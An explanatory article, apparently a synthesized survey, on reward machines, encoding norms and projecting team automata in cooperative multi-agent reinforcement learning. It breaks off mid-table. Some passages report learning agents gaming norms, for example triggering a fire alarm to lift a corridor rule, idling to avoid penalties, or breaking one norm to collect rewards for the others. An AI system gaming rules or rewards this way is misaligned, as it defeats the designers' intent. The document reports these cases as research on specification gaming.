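# Reward machines for shared norms in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

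## Teams of learning agents, norms and reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that specifies when a learning agent earns reward. It reads events, which are named occurrences such as "the robot picks up the coffee", and outputs a number each time it changes state. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea for a single agent. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) extended it to teams. One automaton, the team machine, describes what the whole team has to do, and each agent learns from a smaller automaton derived from it.

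A team machine can also encode a norm, which is a rule about what the team must, may or must not do, such as "only one robot in the corridor at a time". Formally, a norm is the set of event sequences that comply with the rule, so a team has kept the norm exactly when the sequence of events it produced belongs to that set. Giving each agent its own part of the rule is convenient because of how such agents learn, but it leaves open the central question of the subject, which is whether agents that each follow their part also follow the whole rule together.

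### One learner and several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. When it takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. The standard model is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent does not know the probabilities beforehand. It looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

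Q-learning, the algorithm on which the reward machine papers build, keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for every state and action: the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step moves the estimate some way towards what the agent has just experienced:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')\,\big]$$

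The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. With enough exploration and a learning rate that shrinks over time, the estimates converge to the true values, and the agent then does best by picking the action with the highest estimate.

A cooperative Markov game extends the model to $N$ agents. Neary and colleagues write it as $\langle S_1,\dots,S_N, A_1,\dots,A_N, p, R, \gamma\rangle$, where agent $i$ has local states $S_i$ and actions $A_i$. A joint state lists every agent's local state, and a joint action lists one action for each agent. The function $p$ gives the probability of the next joint state, and $R$ gives a single reward that every agent receives. For simplicity, Neary and colleagues also assume that each agent's local state changes with probabilities that do not depend on its teammates, so $p$ is the product of $N$ separate functions. Under that assumption,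 two robots cannot physically get in each other's way and affect each other only through the task.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses a more general model, in which the agents can affect each other's movements and each sees only part of the state. An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved optimally in time polynomial in its size, but the general team problem with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which means roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case.

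Treating the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions makes the learning problem much larger. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid with five possible moves has 500 state-action pairs to learn about. Three such robots have a million joint states and 125 joint actions, which makes 125 million pairs, not counting any record of progress through the task. Neary and colleagues estimate that a central policy for three agents in their own experiments would need about two billion values. A central policy would also need a controller that communicates with every agent at every step. These are good reasons to let each agent learn for itself, but doing so raises two difficulties that Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list among the challenges of the field.

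The first is non-stationarity: the other agents keep changing while one learns. To agent 1, agent 2 is part of the environment, and the probability of the next state given agent 1's own action is

$$\tilde p(s' \mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\;p(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

where $\pi_2$ is agent 2's policy. As agent 2 learns, $\pi_2$ changes, and $\tilde p$ changes with it. The convergence result for Q-learning assumes fixed probabilities and no longer applies. A robot that has learnt to take the left aisle because its partner always took the right one has learnt something that stops being true once the partner changes its habit. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call this the moving target problem. The remedies they survey range from ignoring it, which amounts to treating a teammate's learning as random noise, to modelling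 how the other agents reason.

The other difficulty is credit assignment. All agents receive the same reward, so they cannot tell from it whose actions earned it. If one robot delivers the parcel while its partner wanders about, both receive 1, and the partner's estimates for wandering go up. *LangMARL* (2026) describes the problem as constructing a separate learning signal for each agent from the shared reward. According to *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026), a shared reward makes it hard to scale learning to many agents, and individual rewards suit large teams better. The same paper also says that a shared reward enforces cooperation directly. Individual rewards lose this advantage, because an agent can do well by its own reward while the team fails.

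A compromise is to keep the team reward and add a reward for each agent's part. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) adds such signals to a sparse, equally shared team reward to speed up learning. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an automaton describes each agent's task, and an agent that finishes its task earns a bonus on top of the reward for the team's success. Without the bonus, the agents no longer learnt optimal policies. Automata for individual agents can therefore help with credit assignment, though in that study each agent's task was given separately and did not have to be derived from a common rule.

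### The reward machine

In the form that Neary and colleagues use for teams, a reward machine is a tuple

$$\mathcal R=\langle U,\;u_I,\;\Sigma,\;\delta,\;\sigma,\;F\rangle$$

- $U$ is a finite set of states, and $u_I$ is the initial one;
- $\Sigma$ is a finite set of events;
- $\delta: U\times\Sigma\to U$ is the transition function, which gives the next state for a state and an event;
- $\sigma: U\times U\to\mathbb R$ is the output function, which gives the reward for moving from one state to another;
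- $F\subseteq U$ is the set of completion states.

The reward is 1 when the machine enters a completion state from another state and 0 otherwise, and no transition leads out of a completion state. Both functions may be partial, so a machine need not have a transition for every event in every state.

This definition is narrower than the original. The 2018 machines read sets of propositions rather than single events, and could output a whole reward function, whereas those of Neary and colleagues output a number. The 2018 machines also had no completion states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) added terminal states, at which an episode ends. For teams, single events keep the notation manageable when a machine is divided, and little is lost, since a designer can always name a combination of propositions and treat it as one event.

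The stock example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and then bring it to the office. Let $c$ be the event "the robot gets coffee" and $o$ the event "the robot reaches the office". Three states are enough: $u_0$ (no coffee yet), $u_1$ (coffee in hand) and $u_2$ (delivered), with $F=\{u_2\}$. The transitions are

$$\delta(u_0,c)=u_1,\quad \delta(u_0,o)=u_0,\quad \delta(u_1,c)=u_1,\quad \delta(u_1,o)=u_2.$$

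Suppose the robot passes through the office, gets coffee and comes back. The event sequence is $o,c,o$, and the machine runs as follows, with the reward after each stroke:

$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\;o\,/\,0\;} u_0 \xrightarrow{\;c\,/\,0\;} u_1 \xrightarrow{\;o\,/\,1\;} u_2$$

Now suppose it visits the office twice and gets coffee last:

$$u_0 \xrightarrow{\;o\,/\,0\;} u_0 \xrightarrow{\;o\,/\,0\;} u_0 \xrightarrow{\;c\,/\,0\;} u_1$$

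The two sequences contain the same three events, but only the first completes the task, so $\mathcal R(oco)=1$ and $\mathcal R(ooc)=0$. Within the first sequence, the event $o$ gives a reward of 0 the first time and 1 the second time. The same format can encode a prohibition as well as a series of errands. The office in Toro Icarte and colleagues' example also contains decorations, and if the robot steps on one, the machine enters a fourth state, which it cannot leave and which gives no further reward.

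A reward machine cannot count without limit, because it has finitely many states and so can distinguish histories only as finely as a regular expression can. It can express a condition such as "at most three visits", but not a reward that depends on exactly how often the robot has been somewhere, however large the number.

### From environment states to events

A labelling function $L$ converts the environment's positions and sensor readings into the events that the machine reads. In the 2018 paper, it maps each environment state to the propositions that are true there. Neary and colleagues make it depend on the machine state as well, $L: S\times U\to 2^{\Sigma}$, so that the same position can count as an event at one stage of a task and not at another. If several events occur at once, they feed them to the machine one at a time, in no particular order. This is harmless only if the machine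 ends up in the same state whatever the order, which might not be true for a rule about who goes through a door first. The machine also cannot register anything that $L$ does not turn into an event, even a clear violation of the rule.

Given $L$, an agent can learn from a reward that depends on history by acting on the pair $(s,u)$, the environment state together with the machine state. A robot standing between the coffee machine and the office should go in different directions depending on whether it has the coffee, but if it knows only its position, it has one set of estimates for both cases. Including $u$ gives it separate estimates. The next $u$ follows from the present $u$ and the events that occur, and the reward follows from the two machine states, so the pair contains everything about the past that matters to the reward. The process is therefore Markov again, over $S\times U$, and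 ordinary algorithms apply. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes this as compression, since each machine state encodes how far the agent has advanced towards the goal. For the coffee task, the robot needs at most three times as many states as before, whereas a record of the full history would grow with every step.

### Q-learning with reward machines

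Ordinary Q-learning on the pairs works but wastes experience. The transitions of the machine are known in advance, and Toro Icarte and colleagues exploit this in an algorithm they call Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM. It keeps a separate value function $q_u$ for each machine state $u$. The agent picks its action from the function that belongs to the present machine state. After the step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm updates all the functions. For every $u$ it works out which state $u'$ the machine would have reached from $u$, given the events in $s'$, and what reward $r=\sigma(u,u')$ would have come out, and sets

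$$q_u(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,q_u(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}q_{u'}(s',a')\,\big].$$

These updates are counterfactual for the machine states that the agent was not in. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee while all estimates are still zero, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The actual machine state is $u_0$ and the reward is 0, so $q_{u_0}$ for that step stays at 0. Had the machine been in $u_1$, the same step would have completed the task, so $q_{u_1}$ for that step rises to 0.8. When the robot next walks into the cell from which it took that step, $q_{u_1}$ for the move into the cell rises to $0.8\times0.9\times0.8=0.576$, so the robot is learning the way to the office before it has ever picked up coffee.

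This is valid because the machine state $u$ does not affect the environment's transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, so the imagined experience has the same distribution as real experience. In the tabular case, where the algorithm stores every estimate separately, QRM therefore converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee does not hold with neural networks. In 2020 Toro Icarte and colleagues also described a variant with a single value function that takes $u$ as an input. It behaves identically to QRM in the tabular case and is easier to combine with neural networks, where it performed slightly better.

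The first experiments had one agent and several tasks. In the office grid, over 30 trials on four tasks, QRM soon learnt to solve every task optimally. Hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for each subgoal, settled on worse policies because an agent using the coffee skill goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when another is better placed for the trip to the office. Plain Q-learning had not found an optimal policy when training stopped. It learnt over the same pairs $(s,u)$ as QRM, so QRM's advantage over it came from reusing experience, not from the added memory. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage came from reuse within one reward machine, because QRM also reused each step across all four tasks and plain Q-learning did not.

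### Two rules kept and one broken

Running QRM on the team's joint states and actions, the obvious approach, would again require the two billion values. Neary and colleagues instead divide the team's reward machine among the agents. They project it onto each agent's local event set, the events that concern that agent, to produce a local machine that reads only those events. Each agent then learns its own part for its own reward, which addresses the credit assignment problem. It can also learn without its teammates present, which addresses the moving target created when they all learn at once. But individual rewards again raise the worry that every agent might succeed while the team does not.

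People who split a joint rule into individual ones can easily break it even when each person follows their own. Suppose Ana and Ben close a shop together. Their joint rule is to lock the back door and then set the alarm, because moving the door with the alarm on sets off the siren. Ana's rule is to lock the door before she leaves, and Ben's is to set the alarm before he leaves. One evening, Ben sets the alarm before Ana pulls the door shut and locks it, so the siren goes off.

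The norm allows only the sequence *lock, alarm*, but the evening produced *alarm, lock*. Ana's share of either sequence is *lock* and Ben's is *alarm*, so their separate records are the same for the bad evening as for a good one. Each agent complies locally, because its own event sequence satisfies its local machine, but they do not comply collectively, because the full sequence fails the team machine. Neary and colleagues prove that local and collective compliance coincide for every possible event sequence if the local machines, run together, are equivalent in a precise sense to the team machine. The shop rule, divided in this way, does not meet that condition.

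## Writing a shared norm as a team automaton

To turn a rule into an automaton, a designer has to settle what the machine must keep track of and which event, in which state, counts as a breach. The shop rule is about order. So is "close the pipe before starting the generator", a rule that Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, build into a team task set during a flood. Let $p$ be the event "an agent closes the pipe" and $g$ the event "an agent starts the generator". Two states record whether the pipe is open or closed, and a violation state $v$ records a breach:

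$$\delta(\text{open},p)=\text{closed},\quad \delta(\text{open},g)=v,\quad \delta(\text{closed},p)=\delta(\text{closed},g)=\text{closed}.$$

Designers often write the rule as a formula first and let an algorithm produce the automaton. The usual language is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "if, then" ($\rightarrow$):

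- $\Box\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on;
- $\Diamond\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step;
- $\varphi\,\mathcal U\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that;
- $\varphi\,\mathcal R\,\psi$ ("release"): $\psi$ holds up to and including the step at which $\varphi$ first holds, or to the end if $\varphi$ never does.

The ordering rule is the release formula $p\,\mathcal R\,\neg g$, which forbids anyone from starting the generator until somebody has closed the pipe. The similar until formula, $\neg g\,\mathcal U\,p$, also requires somebody to close the pipe eventually. A team that does nothing therefore satisfies the release formula but violates the until formula.

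A deadline turns a demand into something that an agent can break at a definite moment. Suppose that when an alarm sounds ($b$), some agent must close a valve ($c$) before the tank overflows ($d$). The machine needs a state "idle", a state "due" and the violation state:

$$\delta(\text{idle},b)=\text{due},\quad \delta(\text{due},c)=\text{idle},\quad \delta(\text{due},d)=v.$$

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, call this an achievement obligation and write a formula for its breach: $\Diamond\big(b\wedge(\neg c\;\mathcal U\;d)\big)$. This means that the alarm sounds at some point and nobody closes the valve before the tank overflows. The deadline here is an event. A reward machine has no clock, so a deadline such as "within five steps" needs a tick event and a separate state for each number of steps left. Without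 a deadline, no single event could break the rule, and we could tell only at the end of the episode that nobody had closed the valve.

Mutual exclusion means that two agents may not do or occupy something at the same time. Take a made-up corridor that only one of two agents may occupy. The events are $in_1$, $out_1$, $in_2$ and $out_2$, for agent 1 or agent 2 entering or leaving, and the states are *free*, *1-inside* and *2-inside*. The lawful transitions are

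$$\begin{aligned}\delta(\text{free},in_1)&=\text{1-inside}, & \delta(\text{1-inside},out_1)&=\text{free},\\ \delta(\text{free},in_2)&=\text{2-inside}, & \delta(\text{2-inside},out_2)&=\text{free}.\end{aligned}$$

The team breaks the norm when $in_2$ occurs in *1-inside* or $in_1$ occurs in *2-inside*.

A norm that requires joint action also requires tracking individual agents. In one of the tasks that Neary and colleagues use, three agents have to press coloured buttons to clear each other's way, and the red button works only while agents 2 and 3 both stand on it. Their event set therefore has separate events for each of the two stepping on and stepping off, as well as one for the button being pressed. The machine tracks who is on the button, much as the corridor machine tracks who is inside. Having both agents present breaches the corridor norm but is necessary for progress at the button.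 A rule that two officers must turn their keys together would have the same form as the button rule.

### Norms that never finish

Neary and colleagues use completion machines, which give a reward only when a task is finished. The corridor norm does not fit this format because agents must keep out of each other's way indefinitely, so no event completes the task. The definition also does not allow completion states to have outgoing transitions, and all three lawful states have them. The set $F$ is therefore empty, and the machine outputs 0 for every event sequence, whether the agents always take turns or repeatedly collide.

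A designer can work around this in several ways. The machine can output a negative number on entering $v$, which the general definition of a reward machine permits. Or the designer can add an end-of-shift event that leads from each lawful state to a completion state but does not lead out of $v$, so that the machine gives a reward of 1 for a shift without a breach. The designer can also put the prohibition inside a task machine, as in the generator task, where starting the generator too early leads to an unsafe state from which the team can no longer earn the reward.

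Most published team machines, including the newest, reward task completion and do not encode norms in the social sense. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a team's task. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) derives machines for team tasks from a logical specification. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) extends reward machines to games in which the agents' interests partly conflict.

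An automaton for a prohibition has states and transitions like any other, so a designer can divide it by the same procedure. However, Neary and colleagues state the guarantee about local and collective compliance in terms of completion. For a machine with no completion states, the guarantee is only trivially true, because neither the team machine nor any local machine ever outputs 1.

The experiments apply least to norms. In the buttons task, a coloured region blocks agent 2 until agent 1 has pressed the yellow button, so the agents have to follow the order. This tests whether the team can finish the task, but not whether an agent would wait when the way is open and waiting would reduce its reward, which is the situation where a norm matters.

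Research on norms rarely uses team reward machines. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (2024) designs incentives for self-interested agents and treats automata-based norms as a separate line of work. It presents incentives as a complement to norms, for cases where an authority cannot enforce a rule and can only charge for an action, as London does with road pricing. Neufeld and her co-authors have done the most developed work on automata for norms in reinforcement learning. They build one automaton for each norm but train a single learner. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has many agents, which run on language models and compete with each other, but its norms are sentences in the agents' prompts, and it assumes an oracle that decides whether an agent's transcript breaks them.

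The closest match is *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It starts from one safety formula for the whole team and searches for a set of local formulas, one per agent, that together entail it. The agents then learn which of these certified sets allows them the most reward. This is very close to dividing a norm among learners, but the method guarantees safety by blocking actions rather than by using rewards to teach compliance. No one seems to have divided a team reward machine for a social norm among several learners and tested whether they keep the norm when breaking it would earn them more reward.

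### Three encodings of a breach

The lawful transitions of the corridor machine leave open what happens when agent 2 walks in on agent 1. A designer has at least three options, and the same options apply with the agents swapped:

- Encoding A leaves $\delta(\text{1-inside},in_2)$ undefined.
- Encoding B sets $\delta(\text{1-inside},in_2)=v$ and gives $v$ no outgoing transitions.
- Encoding C sets $\delta(\text{1-inside},in_2)=v$ and adds a loop $\delta(v,e)=v$ for every event $e$.

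In ordinary automata theory, A would be a good way to state the norm, because an automaton rejects any sequence for which it has no transition. Reward machines usually follow a different convention, described by Corazza and colleagues, in which a machine that has no transition for an event stays in its current state and outputs 0, so A does not record the breach.

Suppose agent 1 enters, agent 2 follows it in, agent 1 leaves, and agent 1 comes back while agent 2 is still inside. The team has broken the norm twice. Under A, the run is

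$$\text{free}\xrightarrow{in_1}\text{1-inside}\xrightarrow{in_2}\text{1-inside}\xrightarrow{out_1}\text{free}\xrightarrow{in_1}\text{1-inside}$$

and under B and C it is

$$\text{free}\xrightarrow{in_1}\text{1-inside}\xrightarrow{in_2}v\xrightarrow{out_1}v\xrightarrow{in_1}v.$$

The run under A ends in the same state as the lawful sequence $in_1, out_1, in_1$. Before that, the machine wrongly returns to *free* while agent 2 is in the corridor. After one unrecorded breach, the machine's state no longer matches the world, so it can miss later breaches.

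Undefined transitions do little harm in a task such as the buttons task. Its machine has no transition for "agent 1 reaches the goal" in the early stages, because the event cannot occur while the red region blocks the way. In a norm, however, the missing transitions stand for things that agents can do.

B and C produce the same states when one machine runs by itself, because under the usual convention an event with no transition keeps the machine in $v$, just as a loop does. However, B outputs 0 for every event after the breach, while C lets the designer attach a reward or penalty to each loop transition. The two encodings can also give different results when the designer divides the machine, because the procedure that merges states can compare where an event leads from two states only if both have a transition for that event.

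Neither B nor C can express a duty that arises after a breach, since no event leads out of $v$. Logicians call such a duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to see that an order goes out next. For the corridor, the fallback rule might be that whoever entered last must be the first to leave. This needs a violation state with exits, here for the case in which agent 2 is the intruder:

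$$\begin{aligned}\delta(\text{1-inside},in_2)&=\text{both, 2 last},\\ \delta(\text{both, 2 last},out_2)&=\text{1-inside},\\ \delta(\text{both, 2 last},out_1)&=\text{2-inside}.\end{aligned}$$

The machine can apply one penalty when agent 2 enters and another if agent 1 has to leave first. Its states also stay accurate after a breach, which is not true of any of the three simpler encodings.

The main rule and the fallback rule need separate penalties. Neufeld and colleagues point out that if a designer joins them with "and" in one formula, breaking the main rule already makes the whole formula false, so the agent has no reason to make amends by following the fallback. In their test case, a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market and may meet bandits on the way. One norm forbids dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5, and another requires a merchant under attack to hand over its goods,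 with a penalty of 120. The map forced the trained merchant through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided another, although the route through it offered more resources.

### What a breach should cost

Recording a breach does not by itself change what an agent learns. According to *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), a system can enforce a norm either by preventing the action or by penalising the agent. A component called a shield prevents unsafe actions both during learning and after deployment, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes. If a shield reliably stops agent 2 at the door, the undefined event never occurs, so encoding A is harmless.

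But a team's shield is hard to divide among the agents. If each agent gets an independent list of permitted actions, every combination of permitted actions has to be safe. Suppose two agents are waiting at opposite ends of the empty corridor. Either can safely enter alone, but if each has its own permission to enter, both may go in at once.

When nothing stops the agent from breaching the norm, the consequence of a breach deters it only if it outweighs what the agent gains on its task. Suppose agent 2 arrives at the corridor with a parcel while agent 1 is inside. It can go straight in and deliver after five steps, or wait and deliver after nine. With a reward of 1 for delivery and a discount factor of 0.9, going in is worth $0.9^5\approx0.59$ and waiting is worth $0.9^9\approx0.39$. If the penalty at the entrance is less than 0.20, an agent that learns well will still go straight in.

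Withholding the delivery reward after a breach, as in the generator task, avoids having to choose a penalty size. Going in is now worth 0 and waiting 0.39, so the agent waits. But after one breach, even an accidental one, the agent has no reason to avoid another. Withholding the reward also fails to deter the agent if agent 1 has broken down inside, because the agent can then never deliver lawfully and loses nothing by going in.

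Ending the episode has similar effects if the reward comes only at the end of the task. If rewards arrive along the way, the agent keeps what it has earned and loses only the rest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents can report each other, and an agent that the system removes gets zero reward from then on. Such a threat weakens as the episode goes on, because less reward remains to be lost. It can backfire if every step carries a penalty, because an agent that expects only further penalties would gain by breaking the norm to leave early.

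Rewarding compliance can go wrong when a norm is conditional. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) have an authority attach LTLf formulas to an agent that already has a task, and the agent earns extra reward when its behaviour satisfies them. Neufeld and colleagues show the problem with the norm "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood". The formula for compliance, $\Box(\text{at tree}\rightarrow\neg\text{extract})$, is true at every step at which the merchant has not yet cut wood, even when there is no tree in sight, so the merchant collects the compliance reward $r$ just for staying in the game.

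In their example, a merchant in a dangerous area can obey and sell only ore, cut wood as well and sell both, or stay put and keep failing to escape for 15 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying is worth more than cutting wood only if $r>103.1$, and worth more than staying put only if $r<60.0$, so no value of $r$ meets both conditions. If the designer instead penalizes cutting wood by $r$, the first condition stays the same and the second disappears because staying put no longer earns anything, so any penalty above 103.1 works.

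*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) compares two ways of rewarding an agent for following several norms. The first gives a single reward for fulfilling every norm, so the agent gets no guidance until it has done so. The second gives separate feedback each time the state of one norm changes. This guides the agent from the start, but the agent may settle for breaking one norm and collecting the rewards for the others.

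Penalties do not rule out idleness either, since an agent that never goes near the corridor never breaks the corridor norm. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), a merchant could reach the market only by crossing a dangerous area. When its only norm was to avoid danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. When a more important norm required it to reach the market before sunset, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car that never leaves the garage because it puts avoiding collisions above everything else.

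The size of the penalty needed depends on what the agent would gain by breaking the norm. In the 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues compute the smallest penalties that enforce a given order of priority among norms. For the two norms about danger and bandits, these were 2.9 and 67.7, compared with 5 and 120 found by trial and error in the earlier paper. For the sunset norm and the danger norm, they were 15.5 and 57.5, with the larger penalty on the less important norm. Computing this second pair took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even though it involved only two norms on a small map.

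The 2026 paper instead searches for good penalties through trial runs, and applies them to the arcade game Pac-Man. One norm forbids the player to eat ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. Without the norm, agents trained with one standard algorithm ate 3.6 ghosts per game and scored 1,498 points on average. With a penalty for eating ghosts, they ate 0.005 per game and scored 839. These agents had evidently not become idle, since they won slightly more games than before (89% against 85%) and their score fell by less than the roughly 730 points they gave up by not eating ghosts.

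The penalty also has to apply to every breach. If the machine penalizes only the move into $v$ and then stays there, later breaches go unpenalized. Penalizing every event in $v$, as encoding C permits, does not help, because the agent is penalized whether or not it keeps breaking the rule. Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each breach, to its initial state or its previous one depending on the kind of norm. They note that without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second dangerous area. Returning to the previous state would not suit the corridor machine, because it would go back to *1-inside* with both agents in the corridor. The next $out_1$ would then take it to *free* too early, as in encoding A, with only a penalty added. A machine that reads entries and exits therefore needs the extra states for "both inside".

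Even a well-chosen penalty does not determine how an agent will avoid it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms much as other agents exploit flaws in their reward. For example, if the corridor rule lapsed during a fire alarm, an agent slowed by the rule might learn to set off the alarm.

Credit assignment is a problem for penalties too. When agent 2 enters the corridor while agent 1 is in it, the team machine penalizes both, and agent 1 learns that it can be penalized even when it is there lawfully. Penalizing only agent 2 would require giving agent 2 its own machine that can distinguish a lawful entry from an unlawful one. The event $in_2$ is the same in both cases, so that machine would also have to read $in_1$ and $out_1$.

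## Projecting the team automaton onto one agent

To divide a team machine, the designer first decides which events each agent's machine will read. Neary and colleagues call the events assigned to agent $i$ its local event set, $\Sigma_i$. This set represents the high-level information available to the agent, so it can include events that a teammate causes, if the agent learns of them. Every event of the team machine must belong to at least one local event set, so $\Sigma_1\cup\dots\cup\Sigma_N=\Sigma$. An event in two or more sets is a shared event. In this method a person chooses the sets, but later methods automate the choice.

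The rest is mechanical. Given the team machine and $\Sigma_i$, the designer builds the local machine of agent $i$ as follows:

1. Merge any two states that an unread event connects, meaning an event outside $\Sigma_i$.
2. Check where the agent's own events lead. If one event leads from a merged state to two different merged states, merge those two as well. Repeat until each event leads from a merged state to only one other.
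3. Keep the transitions for events in $\Sigma_i$ and drop the others.
4. Mark a merged state as complete if it contains any completion state of the team machine.

The first step is necessary because a machine cannot change state on an event it does not read. If agent 1 receives no signal when somebody presses the green button, its machine must be in the same state before and after the press.

### The equivalence relation and the local machine

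Formally, the merging defines a relation $\sim_i$ on the states of the team machine, where $u\sim_i w$ means that $u$ and $w$ end up in the same merged state. It is the smallest equivalence relation that obeys two rules:

- **Unread events:** if $\delta(u,e)=u'$ and $e\notin\Sigma_i$, then $u\sim_i u'$.
- **Single successor:** if $u\sim_i w$ and some event $e\in\Sigma_i$ has transitions $\delta(u,e)=u'$ and $\delta(w,e)=w'$, then $u'\sim_i w'$.

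"Equivalence relation" implies that merging is transitive: if $u$ merges with $w$ and $w$ with $x$, then $u$ merges with $x$. "Smallest" means that no states merge unless the rules force them to. The relation sorts the states into classes, and $[u]_i$ denotes the class that contains $u$. These classes become the states of the local machine $\mathcal R_i$. If $U_i$ is its set of states, $u_I^i$ its initial state and $F_i$ its set of completion states, then

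$$U_i=U/{\sim_i},\qquad u_I^i=[u_I]_i,\qquad F_i=\{[u]_i : u\in F\}$$

The quotient $U/{\sim_i}$ is the set of all equivalence classes of $U$ under $\sim_i$. The local transition function has $\delta_i([u]_i,e)=[u']_i$ whenever some member of $[u]_i$ has a transition on $e$ to some member of $[u']_i$. The output $\sigma_i$ is 1 when the machine enters $F_i$ from outside and 0 otherwise.

This definition is permissive in two ways. A class has a transition for an event if any of its members does, even if the event would be impossible or forbidden in all the others. A class also counts as complete if it contains even one completion state. Both are harmless in the task for which Neary and colleagues designed the method, but they cause problems for norms.

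To compute the relation, they apply the unread-events rule first and then merge further states to satisfy the single-successor rule. This takes at most $|U|$ merging steps, since each merge leaves fewer classes than before. For the whole computation they cite an algorithm by Wong from 1998, with a running time of

$$O\big(|U|^7|\Sigma_i|^2+|U|^5|\Sigma_i|+|U|^4\big).$$

Doubling the number of states multiplies the leading term by 128, which would be a serious obstacle for machines with thousands of states. The buttons machine has eight, few enough to merge by hand.

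### What an agent keeps of an event sequence

Projection also applies to event sequences, and here it is simpler: cross out every event that the agent does not read and keep the rest in order. If $\varepsilon$ is the empty sequence and $\xi e$ is the sequence $\xi$ followed by the event $e$, then

$$P_i(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon,\qquad P_i(\xi e)=\begin{cases}P_i(\xi)\,e & \text{if } e\in\Sigma_i,\\ P_i(\xi) & \text{if } e\notin\Sigma_i.\end{cases}$$

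In the shop example, this crossing out reduced both the good and the bad evening to *lock* for Ana. A local machine evaluates the agent only on the events that remain.

Suppose the team machine reads $\xi$ and ends in state $u$, while the local machine reads $P_i(\xi)$. If the team machine had a transition for every event in $\xi$, the local machine ends in $[u]_i$. This is because an event that the local machine doesn't read moves the team machine only within a class, and a local event moves both machines to corresponding states. But if the team machine has no transition for some event and stays in its state, the local machine may still move, because another state in the same class has the transition. After that, the local machine's state may no longer be the class that contains the team machine's state.

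### The buttons task

In the buttons task, agent 1 has to reach a goal behind a red region, while a yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. A button of the same colour opens each region. Agent 1 presses the yellow button so that agent 2 can cross and press the green one. Agent 3 then crosses and joins agent 2 on the red button, which lets agent 1 walk to the goal.

The team machine reads eight events: $yellow$, $green$ and $red$ for the buttons, $goal$ for agent 1's arrival, and $on_2$, $off_2$, $on_3$ and $off_3$ for agents 2 and 3 stepping on and off the red button. Its main line is

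$$u_I\xrightarrow{yellow}u_1\xrightarrow{green}u_2\;\cdots\;u_5\xrightarrow{red}u_6\xrightarrow{goal}u_7$$

with $F=\{u_7\}$. The states between $u_2$ and $u_5$ form a diamond. Nobody is on the red button in $u_2$, only agent 2 in $u_3$, only agent 3 in $u_4$, and both in $u_5$. The event $on_2$ leads from $u_2$ to $u_3$ and from $u_4$ to $u_5$, the event $on_3$ leads from $u_2$ to $u_4$ and from $u_3$ to $u_5$, and the stepping-off events lead back.

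Neary and colleagues choose the following local event sets, and the two rules then give these classes:

| Agent | Local event set | States of the local machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $yellow,\ red,\ goal$ | $\{u_I\},\ \{u_1,u_2,u_3,u_4,u_5\},\ \{u_6\},\ \{u_7\}$ |
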